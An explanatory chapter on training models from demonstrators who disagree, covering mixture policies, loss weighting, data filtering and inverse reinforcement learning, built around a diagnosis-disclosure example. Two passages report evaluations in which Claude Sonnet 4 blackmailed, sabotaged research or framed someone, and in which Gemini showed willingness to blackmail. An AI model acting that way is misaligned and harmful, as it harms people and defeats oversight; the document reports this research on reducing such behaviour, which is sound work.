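Good performance on a task also doesn't show that a policy has kept the alternatives. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared single-output policies with flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, on 28 benchmarks. With the same network design, the two types performed about equally well on most tasks. The researchers looked for separate groups of actions in situations where going left or right was equivalent, and found none. Replacing a policy's random action with the average of 64 possible actions lowered its success rate on the block task only from 97% to 95%. The rate would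 have fallen much further if the policy had been choosing between opposite manoeuvres.

### Switching between demonstrators

A policy that reproduces the mixture of demonstrated choices at every decision can still combine those choices badly. Suppose two drivers each follow a consistent route through ten junctions, turning opposite ways at every one. A policy that considers only the current junction turns each way half the time. The chance that it follows either driver all the way is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, so on almost every trip it switches between their routes and may end up somewhere neither driver was going.

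Memory can prevent this. *Behavior Transformers* gives the policy recent observations as well as the present one, and these may show whose route it is on. A language model uses all the text it has already written. Once an answer has begun by recommending disclosure, its continuation depends mainly on the Tell writers' demonstrations, so a model that fits the data well should vary its advice between answers but not within one. This protection weakens when the earlier text does not reveal whose approach the model is following. For instance, a long care plan might open with practical matters on which everybody agrees, recommend telling the patient, and then, in a section about hospital visits, borrow from a demonstrator who assumed that the patient would not know.

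Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, study two drivers, one who cares more about speed and one who cares more about safety. A policy trained on both drivers' demonstrations drives fast in some situations and cautiously in others. Each driver's behaviour is efficient, meaning that no other policy would be better on one objective without being worse on the other, but the combined policy may not be. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that there are tasks in which, even with unlimited data, some other policy beats the combined one on every objective by at least a third of the largest total reward that their scale allows.

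Picking one driver at random and following them for the whole trip is not always efficient either, because a third way of driving may be both faster and safer than the average of the two drivers. The proof shows that imitating a mixture of good demonstrators does not always give even a reasonable compromise. It concerns particular constructed tasks, so it does not show how often pooled data causes this much harm.

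### Who sets the shares

The 45% for Tell reflects the 100 people the developer recruited, and a different group would have produced a different policy. If people write what they would choose, the gap between patients and relatives in the Chinese studies suggests that a policy trained on patients' answers would recommend Withhold much less often than one trained on relatives'.

The loss gives each demonstration equal weight, so people who contribute more answers have more influence on the policy. If each Withhold writer contributes three answers and everyone else contributes one, the data contain 45 Tell answers, 105 Withhold answers and 20 Ask answers. The policy then recommends Withhold 62% of the time, although no one's opinion has changed. The imbalance can be much larger when the demonstrators are models, since one model can write millions of answers. Combining public datasets, as the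 Amazon team did, also weights each dataset by its size.

The length of an answer can also matter, depending on how the loss is averaged. If every token counts equally, the token that commits an answer to a recommendation has the same weight however long the answer is. Some developers instead average the loss within each answer, which gives each token of a short answer more weight. If the Withhold answers were half as long as the others, their committing tokens would count double, and the policy would recommend Withhold 52% of the time and Tell 33%. The choice of averaging can therefore change which recommendation is most common without anyone noticing.

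### Matching a distribution or giving an acceptable answer

Reproducing the share of demonstrations that give each answer is only useful if the developer wants those proportions. A simulated opinion survey should match the proportions in the population, but somebody asking for advice needs one good answer. The two aims can lead to quite different policies.

Suppose the Tell writers would accept Tell or Ask, the Withhold writers would accept Withhold or Ask, and the Ask writers would accept only Ask. The table shows how often each group would accept the chatbot's answer.

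| Policy | Tell writers | Withhold writers | Ask writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of 45% Tell, 35% Withhold, 20% Ask | 65% | 55% | 20% |
| Always Tell | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always Ask | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A policy that always answers Ask satisfies everybody, but its loss on the demonstrations is infinite because it gives zero probability to 80 of the 100 recorded answers.

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the aim is usually to give a good answer. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation, but a student needs only one. They seek a policy that earns nearly as much average reward as the demonstrator, even if its answers differ from the demonstrator's. They compare two assumptions that could make this possible.

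The demonstrator-class assumption is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known list of candidate policies, Π, while the reward function can be anything. Maximum likelihood works well under this assumption. If the demonstrator is always correct, the error of maximum likelihood after m demonstrations is at most of order log|Π|/m, where |Π| is the number of policies in the list.

The reward-class assumption is that the true reward function belongs to a known list of candidates, R. The demonstrator can choose among correct answers in any way. If the demonstrator is always correct, this assumption is weaker than a similar one about the demonstrator's habits. For example, it is easier to describe what makes a proof correct than to predict which proof a particular mathematician will write. If 20 questions have three correct answers each, one reward function describes all the correct answers,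 but a demonstrator might use any one, any two or all three of the correct answers to each question. That makes 7²⁰ possible habits, or about 80 quadrillion, even if the demonstrator uses the chosen answers equally often.

### How maximum likelihood can fail when every demonstration is correct

Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can fail even when there are only a few candidate reward functions. In their simplest construction, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one candidate reward function only 0 is correct, and under the other both are. The first is the true one, so every demonstration is 0, which is consistent with both candidates. A policy that answers 0 to the questions in the training data and 1 to all others is correct under the second candidate, and it gives the demonstrations the highest possible probability. If almost none of the new questions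 appeared in the training data, this policy answers nearly all of them incorrectly.

That failure depends on a tie, since a policy that always answers 0 fits equally well. Maximum likelihood can also fail without a tie, even with the natural remedy of allowing only one policy per reward function, the one that chooses evenly among the answers that function accepts. For example, a question might have 20 possible answers, of which the true reward function accepts 11 and a rival accepts 10, with only one answer on both lists. The demonstrator always gives that shared answer. The even policy for the true function gives it with probability 1/11, and the even policy for the rival gives it with probability 1/10. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses the rival, whose policy is correct one time in ten, and more demonstrations of the same answer strengthen that choice.

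These constructions are artificial. A pretrained language model has learned a lot about which answers resemble each other, and would probably not switch from 0 to 1 just because a question was new. But the constructions do show that correct demonstrations and a good fit do not guarantee correct answers by themselves. Something else has to rule out the bad policies, presumably the network's design and pretraining in practice.

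### A learner that weighs reward functions

Joshi and colleagues propose a method that never tries to predict the demonstrator. It gives each candidate reward function a weight of 1 and then takes the training questions one at a time:

1. For each possible answer, add up the weights of the reward functions that count it as correct. Choose the answer with the largest total.
2. Look at the demonstrated answer. If a reward function counts it as wrong, set that function's weight to zero.
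3. If a reward function counts the demonstrated answer as correct but the learner's own answer as wrong, double its weight.
4. Leave the other weights alone.

The learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, even though it receives no feedback on whether its own answers are correct. Because it chooses the answer with the greatest total weight, the reward functions that accept only the demonstrated answer have at most as much total weight as those that accept only the learner's answer. Step 2 removes the second group and step 3 doubles the weight of the first, so the total weight never rises above its starting value of |R|. The true reward function always accepts the demonstration, so it is never removed, and its weight doubles with each mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed |R|.

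With 1,024 candidates, that means at most ten mistakes. Without the doubling, a rule that only eliminates candidates and takes a majority vote among the rest can make hundreds.

To get a policy for new questions, the learner goes through the training data once and keeps a copy of its policy from each step. It then answers each new question with a randomly chosen copy. If the demonstrations are always correct, the error is of order log|R|/m, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and m is the number of demonstrations. Doubling m roughly halves the error, and squaring |R| only doubles it. If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, the learner changes the weights more gently and the error falls more slowly, in the worst case at a rate of 1/√m.

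It is too early to treat this method as a replacement for SFT. A direct implementation keeps a separate weight for every reward function, and the number of weights grows exponentially with the number of parameters that describe the reward functions. Joshi and colleagues leave open which reward functions a developer should list and whether a workable approximation would beat SFT on a real language model.

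### Giving several responses

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, let the learner return k responses and count only the best one. This helps most when the demonstrator is unreliable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the demonstrator gives the correct one 52% of the time. If the learner may return only one answer, it has to work out which is slightly more common, and it needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations to come within ε of the demonstrator's success rate. If it may return two, it can give both answers, and one of them is always correct.

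In general, allowing two or more responses reduces the number of demonstrations needed from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. For an ε of 0.01, this is a reduction from 10,000 to 100, before multiplying by factors that depend on the list of reward functions. The learner picks responses that together cover as much of the weight as possible. It also never sets a weight to zero, so a single demonstration cannot permanently eliminate a reward function.

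Chakraborty and Ma also consider a stricter test that suits conflicting values better. Their standard test assumes that one unknown reward function is the true one, while the stricter test requires a single policy to do nearly as well as the demonstrator under every candidate reward function. The improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε still holds under the stricter test, but a further improvement, which grows with the number of responses in the standard test, can disappear.

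They also describe a special case in which the learner needs no demonstrations. If the demonstrator's answers are the best possible under every candidate reward function, then some response must be best under all of them. The learner can find it by adding up the candidates' rewards for each response and choosing the largest total. The same calculation selects Ask in the table above, but it requires the developer to know what each group would accept.

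Counting only the best response is reasonable when a user can recognise a working program among several. It is lenient for a value conflict, because a chatbot that offers both Tell and Withhold would pass under both groups' reward functions, even if each group thinks the chatbot should never have suggested the other's answer.

### What one correct answer leaves out

A demonstration shows that one answer is acceptable, but not whether any others are. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) work out how much harder this makes learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard mathematical account of when a system can learn a rule from a limited number of examples. In their version, each question has a set of at most ℓ correct answers. A candidate rule specifies a set of correct answers for every question, and the learner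 succeeds if its answer is in the true set.

A learner can fail even if it picks a rule consistent with the demonstrations. Suppose the correct answers are always 1 and 2, and the demonstrator always gives 2. A rule that accepts 2 and 3 fits the demonstrations, but a learner that follows it may always answer 3. The learner has to look for answers accepted by all the rules consistent with the demonstrations. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, with finitely many possible answers, demonstrations suffice exactly when a related problem is learnable. In that problem, the correct answers are those that up to ℓ + 1 rules have in common, and each example reveals all of them. The number ℓ + 1 appears because, if a collection of sets with at most ℓ members each has no member common to all, then some ℓ + 1 of those sets already have none in common.

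Seeing every correct answer to a question, rather than just one, can make learning much easier. In one example, all the rules but one accept answer 1 to every question, along with either 2 or 3. The last rule always accepts 2 and 3 but never 1. The full set of correct answers to a single question shows whether the last rule is the true one. If it is, the learner can always answer 2, and otherwise it can always answer 1. But if the demonstrator happens never to use answer 1, the demonstrations fit both kinds of rule, and no number of them is enough. Even when demonstrations are enough, the number required can grow like 1/ε^ℓ, compared with roughly 1/ε for full sets. This suggests that asking demonstrators which other answers they would accept may help more than asking them for further demonstrations.

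### When no answer is acceptable to everyone

The fastest of these results assume that a single reward function, or rule, counts every demonstration as correct. This assumption is plausible for proofs, but it fails for the diagnosis question if the candidate reward functions are the three groups' own standards. The learner of Joshi and colleagues sets the weights of the Withhold and Ask writers' functions to zero after the first Tell demonstration, and the weight of the Tell writers' function to zero after the first Withhold demonstration, so it has no candidates left.

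Their version for imperfect demonstrators keeps all the candidates. If every group accepts Ask, the learner answers Ask from the first question, because Ask always has the largest total weight. So the learner doesn't need a reward function under which every demonstration is correct, as long as there is an answer that every group accepts.

Now suppose that each group accepts only its own answer. The gentler version still guarantees a policy that does nearly as well as the demonstrators under every candidate reward function. Together, the demonstrators satisfy the Tell writers 45% of the time, the Withhold writers 35% and the Ask writers 20%. A policy that does at least as well for every group must choose Tell at least 45% of the time, Withhold at least 35% and Ask at least 20%. These minimums add up to 100%, so the only policy that qualifies is the mixture that maximum likelihood would have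 produced, even though this version aims for reward rather than resemblance to the demonstrations.

A chatbot that showed two of the three answers, chosen at random, would include each group's answer two thirds of the time, which is more often than the mixture does for any group. But this again counts a response as a success even when it also includes advice the group rejects.

The problem is harder if the developer doesn't know which answers are acceptable together. Hanneke and colleagues examine a case with three answers in which the possible sets of acceptable answers are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Any two of these sets share an answer, but no answer is in all three. Suppose that Withhold and Ask are both acceptable in two thirds of families, whose demonstrators choose evenly between them, and that only Tell is acceptable in the rest. Each answer then makes up a third of the demonstrations.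 Always choosing Tell would be wrong in two thirds of families, while always choosing either of the others would be wrong in one third. If Tell and Withhold switch roles, the demonstrations look the same, but Withhold becomes the worst answer. Hanneke and colleagues show that in a case like this every learner, however much data it has, does worse than the benchmark by at least 1/9 under some arrangement of the acceptable answers.

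Joshi and colleagues briefly suggest that, on questions without a clear consensus, a model should give a fuller answer that reflects the uncertainty rather than try to match the distribution of answers in a particular population. For the diagnosis question, the chatbot might explain why some families tell the patient and others don't, and what each choice risks. That may well be better advice than a random draw from the mixture. But none of the 100 demonstrators wrote this fourth answer, so direct imitation has no example of it to copy. Someone who believes that concealing a diagnosis is a serious wrong might also object to a chatbot that presents it as one of several reasonable options.

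## Choosing which demonstrations to imitate

With equal weights, the policy recommends Tell 45% of the time because 45 of the 100 answers do. A developer who wants a different result can keep the loss and change how much each demonstration counts. Giving demonstration i a weight w_i turns the loss into

loss = −Σ w_i log π(y_i | x_i)

Discarding an answer sets its weight to 0, and including it twice sets its weight to 2. The policy then matches each answer's share of the total weight, so if every Ask answer counts four times, the policy recommends Ask half the time. Weights can produce any mixture of Tell, Withhold and Ask, but never an answer that nobody wrote. To get a new answer, the developer has to influence what the demonstrators write.

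### Guidelines and selected demonstrators

InstructGPT is a well-documented early example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Candidates first took a test with four parts:

- They flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
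- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7.
- They said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and a writing score of 6, though they made the final choice by judgement.

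A test like this can select for values as well as skill. Suppose the researchers rank the answers to the diagnosis question with Tell first, Ask second and Withhold third. The Tell writers agree with all three comparisons in that ranking, the Ask writers with one and the Withhold writers with none, so a 75% cut-off on such questions would admit only Tell writers. Researchers who ranked the answers Ask, Withhold, Tell would admit only Ask writers. The real test probably had a much weaker effect, because on ordinary prompts a candidate who disagrees with the researchers has often just been careless. The selected contractors still agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had taken no test agreed 77.3% of the time.

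The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. Contractors were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The order could easily change how a contractor responds. For example, if a user wants a cover story to keep a diagnosis from a relative, a contractor who puts helpfulness first would write one, while a contractor who puts harmlessness first might refuse.

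Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, rather than human values in general. It also rests on very few examples of moral advice. By the project's labels, about 0.3% of the 12,725 SFT training prompts, or roughly 40, asked for a moral judgement.

### Models that write to a specification

Developers now publish long documents that describe how their models should behave, and models write many of the demonstrations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such document as a target for training and evaluation. In one example from the document, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer provides the plan, and an answer that starts by raising ethical questions violates the specification. Many thoughtful demonstrators would start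 with those questions. OpenAI accepts that in many cases "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that greater intelligence would not tell a model which trade-offs to make. OpenAI's staff therefore choose the trade-offs. Any employee can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, write that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain how they turned it into demonstrations:

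1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs advice about a difficult problem with fairly high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it.
5. Generate an answer under an extra instruction that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

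The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the results and placed it in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this training, it did one of these things 22% of the time. The rate fell to about 1% with the full process, but only to 19% without the final rewriting step.

They also tried simple selection, generating situations much like the test and training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When they used extra instructions to elicit more ethical reasoning in the answers, and again kept only good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets of demonstrations showed the right action, so the reasons in the answers evidently made much of the difference. Hardly anyone defends blackmail, though, so these results are weak evidence of how the process would work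 on a question that divides people.

If a specification favoured disclosure on the diagnosis question, Claude would rewrite every answer towards Tell, so the data would not contain the disagreement.

Even when demonstrations all agree, they can leave partly open what a model should learn from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small language model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, in different ways. One copy's documents explained them by the value of affordability, and the other's by a preference for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements of these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

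Tell answers are ambiguous in the same way. One demonstrator may recommend Tell because concealment is dishonest, and another because patients have a right to decide about their own care. These two demonstrators would give different advice about a patient who has asked not to know. A developer who keeps only the Tell answers has settled the original question, but the model's advice about this patient may depend on what it learned earlier.

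### Matching an existing policy

A developer can also judge new demonstrations by how well they fit the ones already collected. Gandhi and colleagues, who found that a second operator's demonstrations could make a robot's policy worse, built a score for this. They train five networks on the original demonstrations and compare each newly demonstrated action with the networks' prediction:

compatibility = 1 − min(d² / λ, 1) in a familiar situation
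compatibility = 1 in an unfamiliar situation

Here d² is the squared difference between the demonstrated and predicted actions, and λ is a tolerance. A situation counts as familiar if the five networks make similar predictions. With the tolerance of 0.4 that the researchers used for the square nut, a squared difference of 0.1 gives a score of 0.75, and a squared difference of 0.4 or more gives 0. New behaviour therefore scores high where the policy is unsure and low where it is confident.

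Filtering out low-scoring actions helped in some tasks. It raised success on the square nut task with the least compatible operator's data from 27.3% to 37.3%, close to the 38.7% the policy had achieved without that operator. In the hammer task, success after filtering was only 12.0% and 4.0% with the two least compatible operators' data, far below the original 24.7%.

Guiding people while they demonstrated worked better. The interface first showed each participant five examples of the original style. A light then turned green or red as they moved the robot, and the system rejected any demonstration in which more than 5% of the actions scored 0. After a rejection, participants saw the three worst stretches and a similar moment from an original demonstration. The table gives the success rates of policies trained on the original data alone and with each kind of added data.

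| Task | Participants | Original data | With unguided additions | With guided additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut, simulated | 16 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in drawer, simulated | 4 | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Fried egg onto plate, real robot | 4 | 60% | 30% | 85% |

The largest gains may partly reflect practice, since participants in the hammer and egg tasks always did the unguided session first. In the round-nut study, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one condition, so its smaller gain is better evidence.

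In the egg task, the original operator tilted the pan forwards and some newcomers tilted it sideways. A policy trained on both styles moved sideways and forwards, then failed. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the first demonstrator's preferences as correct. If the first person pours the cereal before the milk, the system will steer later demonstrators towards the same order, whatever their own preferences.

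A similar system for written advice would make the outcome depend on who answered first. If the Tell writers came first, for example, it would mark Withhold answers as incompatible. Guidance would also hide the disagreement more than filtering does. A developer who filters can keep and count the rejected answers, but if a Withhold writer learns to write Tell answers, the data will look as if the writers agreed.

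### Weights learned from a few rankings

In *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) learn from demonstrations that range from expert performances to complete failures. Their method, CAIL, learns a weight for each demonstrated action from a ranking of a few demonstrations. In the main experiments, the researchers ranked 5% of the demonstrations, or 10 out of 200.

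CAIL builds on a form of IRL in which two networks train against each other. One is the policy. The other learns to distinguish the demonstrators' actions from the policy's, and its judgements supply a reward function. Each round of training then has five steps:

1. Take a trial training step on all the demonstrations, using their current weights.
2. Score the ranked demonstrations with the reward function that results.
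3. Compare the scores with the ranking. A pair in the right order adds nothing to the ranking loss, and a pair in the wrong order adds the gap between its scores. If the better demonstration scores 3 and the worse one scores 5, the loss is 2.
4. Adjust every weight in the direction that would have made the ranking loss smaller after the trial step.
5. Undo the trial step, take a real one with the new weights, and begin again.

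The fourth step lets a few rankings affect demonstrations that nobody ranked. Apart from a rescaling that keeps the average weight at 1, the rule is

change in w_i = α × μ × (G · g_i)

The gradient g_i describes how the imitation loss on action i changes with the network's parameters, and G describes the same for the ranking loss after the trial step. The step sizes are α and μ. The product G · g_i is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so an action gains weight if learning from it also helps the model reproduce the ranking, and loses weight if learning from it makes this harder.

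CAIL did well on tasks with a clear goal. When a simulated arm had to reach a target, CAIL's average score was −7.8, compared with −25.9 for the same form of IRL without weights and −4.3 for an ideal policy. When an arm had to carry a bottle past an obstacle, CAIL succeeded in all 100 trials in simulation and all 100 on a real robot, while the unweighted method succeeded in 87 and 33. In a walking task, CAIL's lead over the next-best method was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.14). The demonstrations came from policies of known quality, and CAIL gave the better demonstrations higher weights on average.

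CAIL needed little ranking. In the reaching task, it scored −8.0 when the researchers ranked only two of the 200 demonstrations and −7.8 when they ranked all of them. A method that learns a reward function from the ranked demonstrations alone scored −83.7 with two ranked. One comparison was thus enough for CAIL to separate useful from useless behaviour in the whole dataset, but people who disagree about what is correct might rank those two demonstrations differently.

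### Whether such weights are neutral

A developer might argue that learned weights are neutral between demonstrators. On this view, there is a common standard of quality and the weights measure it, so better demonstrations should count for more.

When demonstrations conflict because the demonstrators differ in skill, it is reasonable to assume a common standard. Anyone would agree that a robot arm should reach its target without spinning around and wasting energy, and a novice would rather have made the expert's demonstration. Cao and Sadigh (2021) make this assumption explicit in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*. They weight each demonstration by whether the learning robot could reproduce the movement and how much reward the movement earns, using the same reward function for every demonstrator.

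Measuring the quality of demonstrations can go wrong even when people agree on the standard. Cao and Sadigh note that a car starting near its destination earns more reward than one starting far away, however well each is driven. Weighting by raw reward would discard the demonstrations from difficult starting points, so Cao and Sadigh adjust for where each one begins. Zhang and colleagues warn against asking people how confident they are in a demonstration, because a cautious person may give a lower figure than an optimist for the same performance. These problems have technical fixes because everyone agrees on what the measurement is for.

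When demonstrations conflict over values, there is no common standard for judging them. Suppose a developer weights the 100 answers to the diagnosis question by one person's ranking, giving the first choice a weight of 2, the second 1 and the third 0.5. The resulting policy depends on whose ranking the developer used.

| Person who ranks the answers | Tell | Withhold | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (equal weights) | 45% | 35% | 20% |
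| A Tell writer | 71% | 14% | 16% |
| A Withhold writer | 20% | 62% | 18% |
| An Ask writer | 23% | 36% | 41% |

The weights are invented, but CAIL's update rule would move them in these directions. CAIL could also reach a ranking loss of zero whoever did the ranking, because the loss measures only whether the model has reproduced that person's order. The weights therefore measure agreement with the ranker, and calling them "confidence" or "quality" presents a choice between values as a technical finding about the data.

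The developer could ask all 100 people to compare each pair of answers and use the majority's view. In the example, majorities prefer Ask to both other answers and Withhold to Tell, so Tell would count least even though it was the most common answer. That might be sensible, but the developer would have to justify settling the conflict by majority rule. Keeping the weights equal isn't neutral either, because it lets whoever recruited the demonstrators decide.

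Weights can still be used more modestly, to compare answers that make the same recommendation. Withhold writers can agree that a clear, kind Withhold answer is better than a rambling one, and Tell writers can do the same for theirs. The developer could rank answers only within each group and rescale the weights to keep each group's total fixed, for example at 35 for Withhold. Skill would then determine which Withhold answers the policy copies most closely, and the developer would set the 35% separately, where other people can see it and object. This requires knowing which answers belong together, which is easy with three labelled recommendations and much harder in a large dataset.

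### Deleting one side of a conflict

The crudest way to set the target is to give one side zero weight. If the developer deletes the 35 Withhold answers, 45 Tell and 20 Ask answers remain, so the best-fitting policy for that prompt recommends Tell 69% of the time and Ask 31%. But users will also ask about diagnoses in words that aren't in the data, and the policy's advice to them depends on how it generalises from everything else it learned.

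Researchers at Google DeepMind examined how well deletion works in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), an informal research update. A companion post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, attributes much of the Gemini models' behaviour to SFT, which makes filtering the SFT data an obvious way to remove unwanted traits. The researchers studied date confusion, where the model doubts that the year is 2026, and willingness to commit blackmail in a contrived test.

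Researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model, keeping the prompts the same while changing the source of the answers. Answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on both traits. The answers originally used for Olmo, which came from two other models, did not, so the traits came largely from the answers.

The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. For 734 prompts, the Gemini or Olmo answer mentioned a date, and for 540, one of the answers involved roleplay. They compared several ways of treating these prompts, using the first group for date confusion and the second for blackmail.

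| Answers on the linked prompts | Answers on all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Almost unchanged |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |

Dropping the linked prompts and replacing their answers both remove every Gemini answer that the filter caught. Replacement also adds several hundred examples of another model answering the same prompts without the trait, which was enough to remove the trait. When the prompts were dropped, the model seems to have learned how to respond to them from related behaviour in the remaining Gemini answers. The researchers can't say whether it inferred a general character from those answers or picked up milder versions of the trait that the filter had missed.

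Blackmail was especially hard to isolate, because using Gemini's answers on 89 prompts that involved refusals, less than 1% of the data, increased it. Another trait, expressing negative emotion when a user keeps saying that the model is wrong, changed with the set of prompts but depended little on which model wrote the answers, so replacing answers does not fix every trait.

Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere too, though the evidence comes from preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 60,000 preference pairs did not make a model less sycophantic, although removing 30,000 with the same method had earlier reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens from preference data removed deliberately planted traits less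 reliably when the traits were broad and diffuse. An attitude to families and illness would probably be a broad trait.

If value conflicts behave like date confusion, deleting the Withhold answers could leave much of the Withhold view in place. The same demonstrators may have advised other users to soften bad news, to let the eldest son speak to the doctor or to spare a grandmother the details of an accident. A policy trained on those answers might still recommend hiding a diagnosis when a user phrases the question in a new way. The developer might have to replace the Withhold answers with Tell answers to the same prompts to remove the view reliably. Replacement is a stronger intervention than deletion because it trains the policy to take the opposite view on those prompts.

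The study did not test this. Doubting the date is a mistake and blackmail is misconduct, so neither trait represents one side of a reasonable disagreement. The traits also came from a single model, whose answers are probably more consistent in character than those of 35 people who happen to agree about diagnoses. With human demonstrators, less of the deleted view might remain in the rest of the data. A direct test would train three policies, one on all the answers, one with the Withhold answers deleted, and one with them replaced. It would then compare the policies' advice on disclosure questions that no demonstrator had seen.

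## Inferring each demonstrator's values and combining them

Weighting changes how much of each answer the policy copies, but it cannot produce an answer nobody wrote. A developer who wants a compromise can instead use IRL to infer what each demonstrator values, combine the resulting reward functions, and train a policy on the combination. The developer has to choose an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's rankings or reward functions into one.

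### A couple teaching a robot to drive

In *Learning from Disagreeing Demonstrators*, da Silva (2009) imagines a married couple who teach a robot to drive their children to school. One parent drives aggressively and the other passively. Da Silva considers it unfair to let one parent do all the teaching, since neither style is better in every situation.

Both parents want fewer crashes and shorter rides, and they differ only over how much risk a quicker ride is worth. Such preferences are called comonotonic, meaning that everyone ranks the possible values of each single aspect in the same order. Assuming comonotonic preferences is reasonable for driving. The assumption would also suit the diagnosis question if all 100 demonstrators wanted the patient to be both well informed and free of distress, but it would fail if some thought it good for a family to decide on a patient's behalf and others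 thought it bad.

Teaching has two stages. Each parent first drives the route several times, and the robot records what it perceived and what the driver did. A policy built from the pooled records might jump between the two styles at random. In the second stage, the robot therefore simulates trips and each parent criticises them. Every record carries a confidence, c, which changes after each critique:

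new c = old c + r × f(feedback)

Here r is the critic's reputation, and f turns praise or blame into a number. The robot becomes less likely to use low-confidence records.

A parent might praise whatever resembles their own driving. To discourage this, the robot compares the trips before and after each critique. The critic's reputation rises by a fixed amount if the later trip is at least as good in every aspect and better in one, and falls by the same amount if it is at least as bad in every aspect and worse in one. For example, neither parent could deny that cutting the ride from 20 minutes to 18 without any more crashes is an improvement.

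However, this rule does not cover the trade-off that the couple disagree about. If a critique cuts the ride to 15 minutes but adds a crash, the critic's reputation stays the same. A parent who always praises fast driving can therefore keep their influence, as long as each change makes the ride faster but less safe. The rule helps the robot avoid driving that is both slower and more dangerous than it needs to be, but it gives the parents little reason to be fair to each other. The paper contains no experiments, and da Silva acknowledges that the claim about incentives still needs validating.

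### One reward function for each demonstrator

The couple's disagreement has a simple mathematical form. Each parent scores a trip by the same aspects but gives them different weights:

reward = w₁ × (first aspect) + w₂ × (second aspect) + …

Suppose both parents deduct 1 point for every minute, while the aggressive one deducts 5 points for a near miss and the cautious one deducts 30. A route that saves 10 minutes but adds one near miss is then worth 5 points to the aggressive parent and −20 to the cautious one.

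Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this structure for values in general. Their system learns what each value means in a particular setting, then how much weight each person gives it. They test it on simulated firefighters and on route choices in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The road task is difficult because the values are correlated. If the fastest route is usually also the safest, choosing it reveals little about whether a driver cares more about speed or safety.

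In *Learning from Diverse Experts*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) infer how each demonstrator would score behaviour on each objective, and penalise differences in these scores across demonstrators. This leaves most of the disagreement in the weights the demonstrators give the objectives, so the system can also serve someone whose weights match none of theirs. The penalty makes sense if people agree on how to score each objective, but it would understate any genuine disagreement about the scoring.

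Looking for a single reward function that fits everyone can work when demonstrators differ only in skill. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) find every reward function under which a demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour by no more than a stated amount, then keep only the functions that meet this condition for all the demonstrators. Each new demonstrator can narrow the set further. But if a developer applied this method to the diagnosis question and treated everyone as perfectly skilled, the Tell answers would rule out any function that scores another answer above Tell, and the Withhold and Ask answers would do the same for Withhold and Ask. The remaining functions would give all three answers the same score, so the developer couldn't use them to choose between the answers.

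If the data show who gave each demonstration, the developer can run IRL on each person's demonstrations separately. Many methods assume that people choose better behaviour more often, but not always:

P(behaviour) = exp(reward) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(reward) over everything the person could have done, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This model is called maximum-entropy IRL, and with only two options it has the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. As with any IRL, the result depends on an assumption about how people turn their values into actions.

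### When nobody recorded who demonstrated what

Without names, a developer has to work out which demonstrations belong together while also inferring the reward functions. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, alternate between the two tasks:

1. Choose a number of groups and give each a random reward function.
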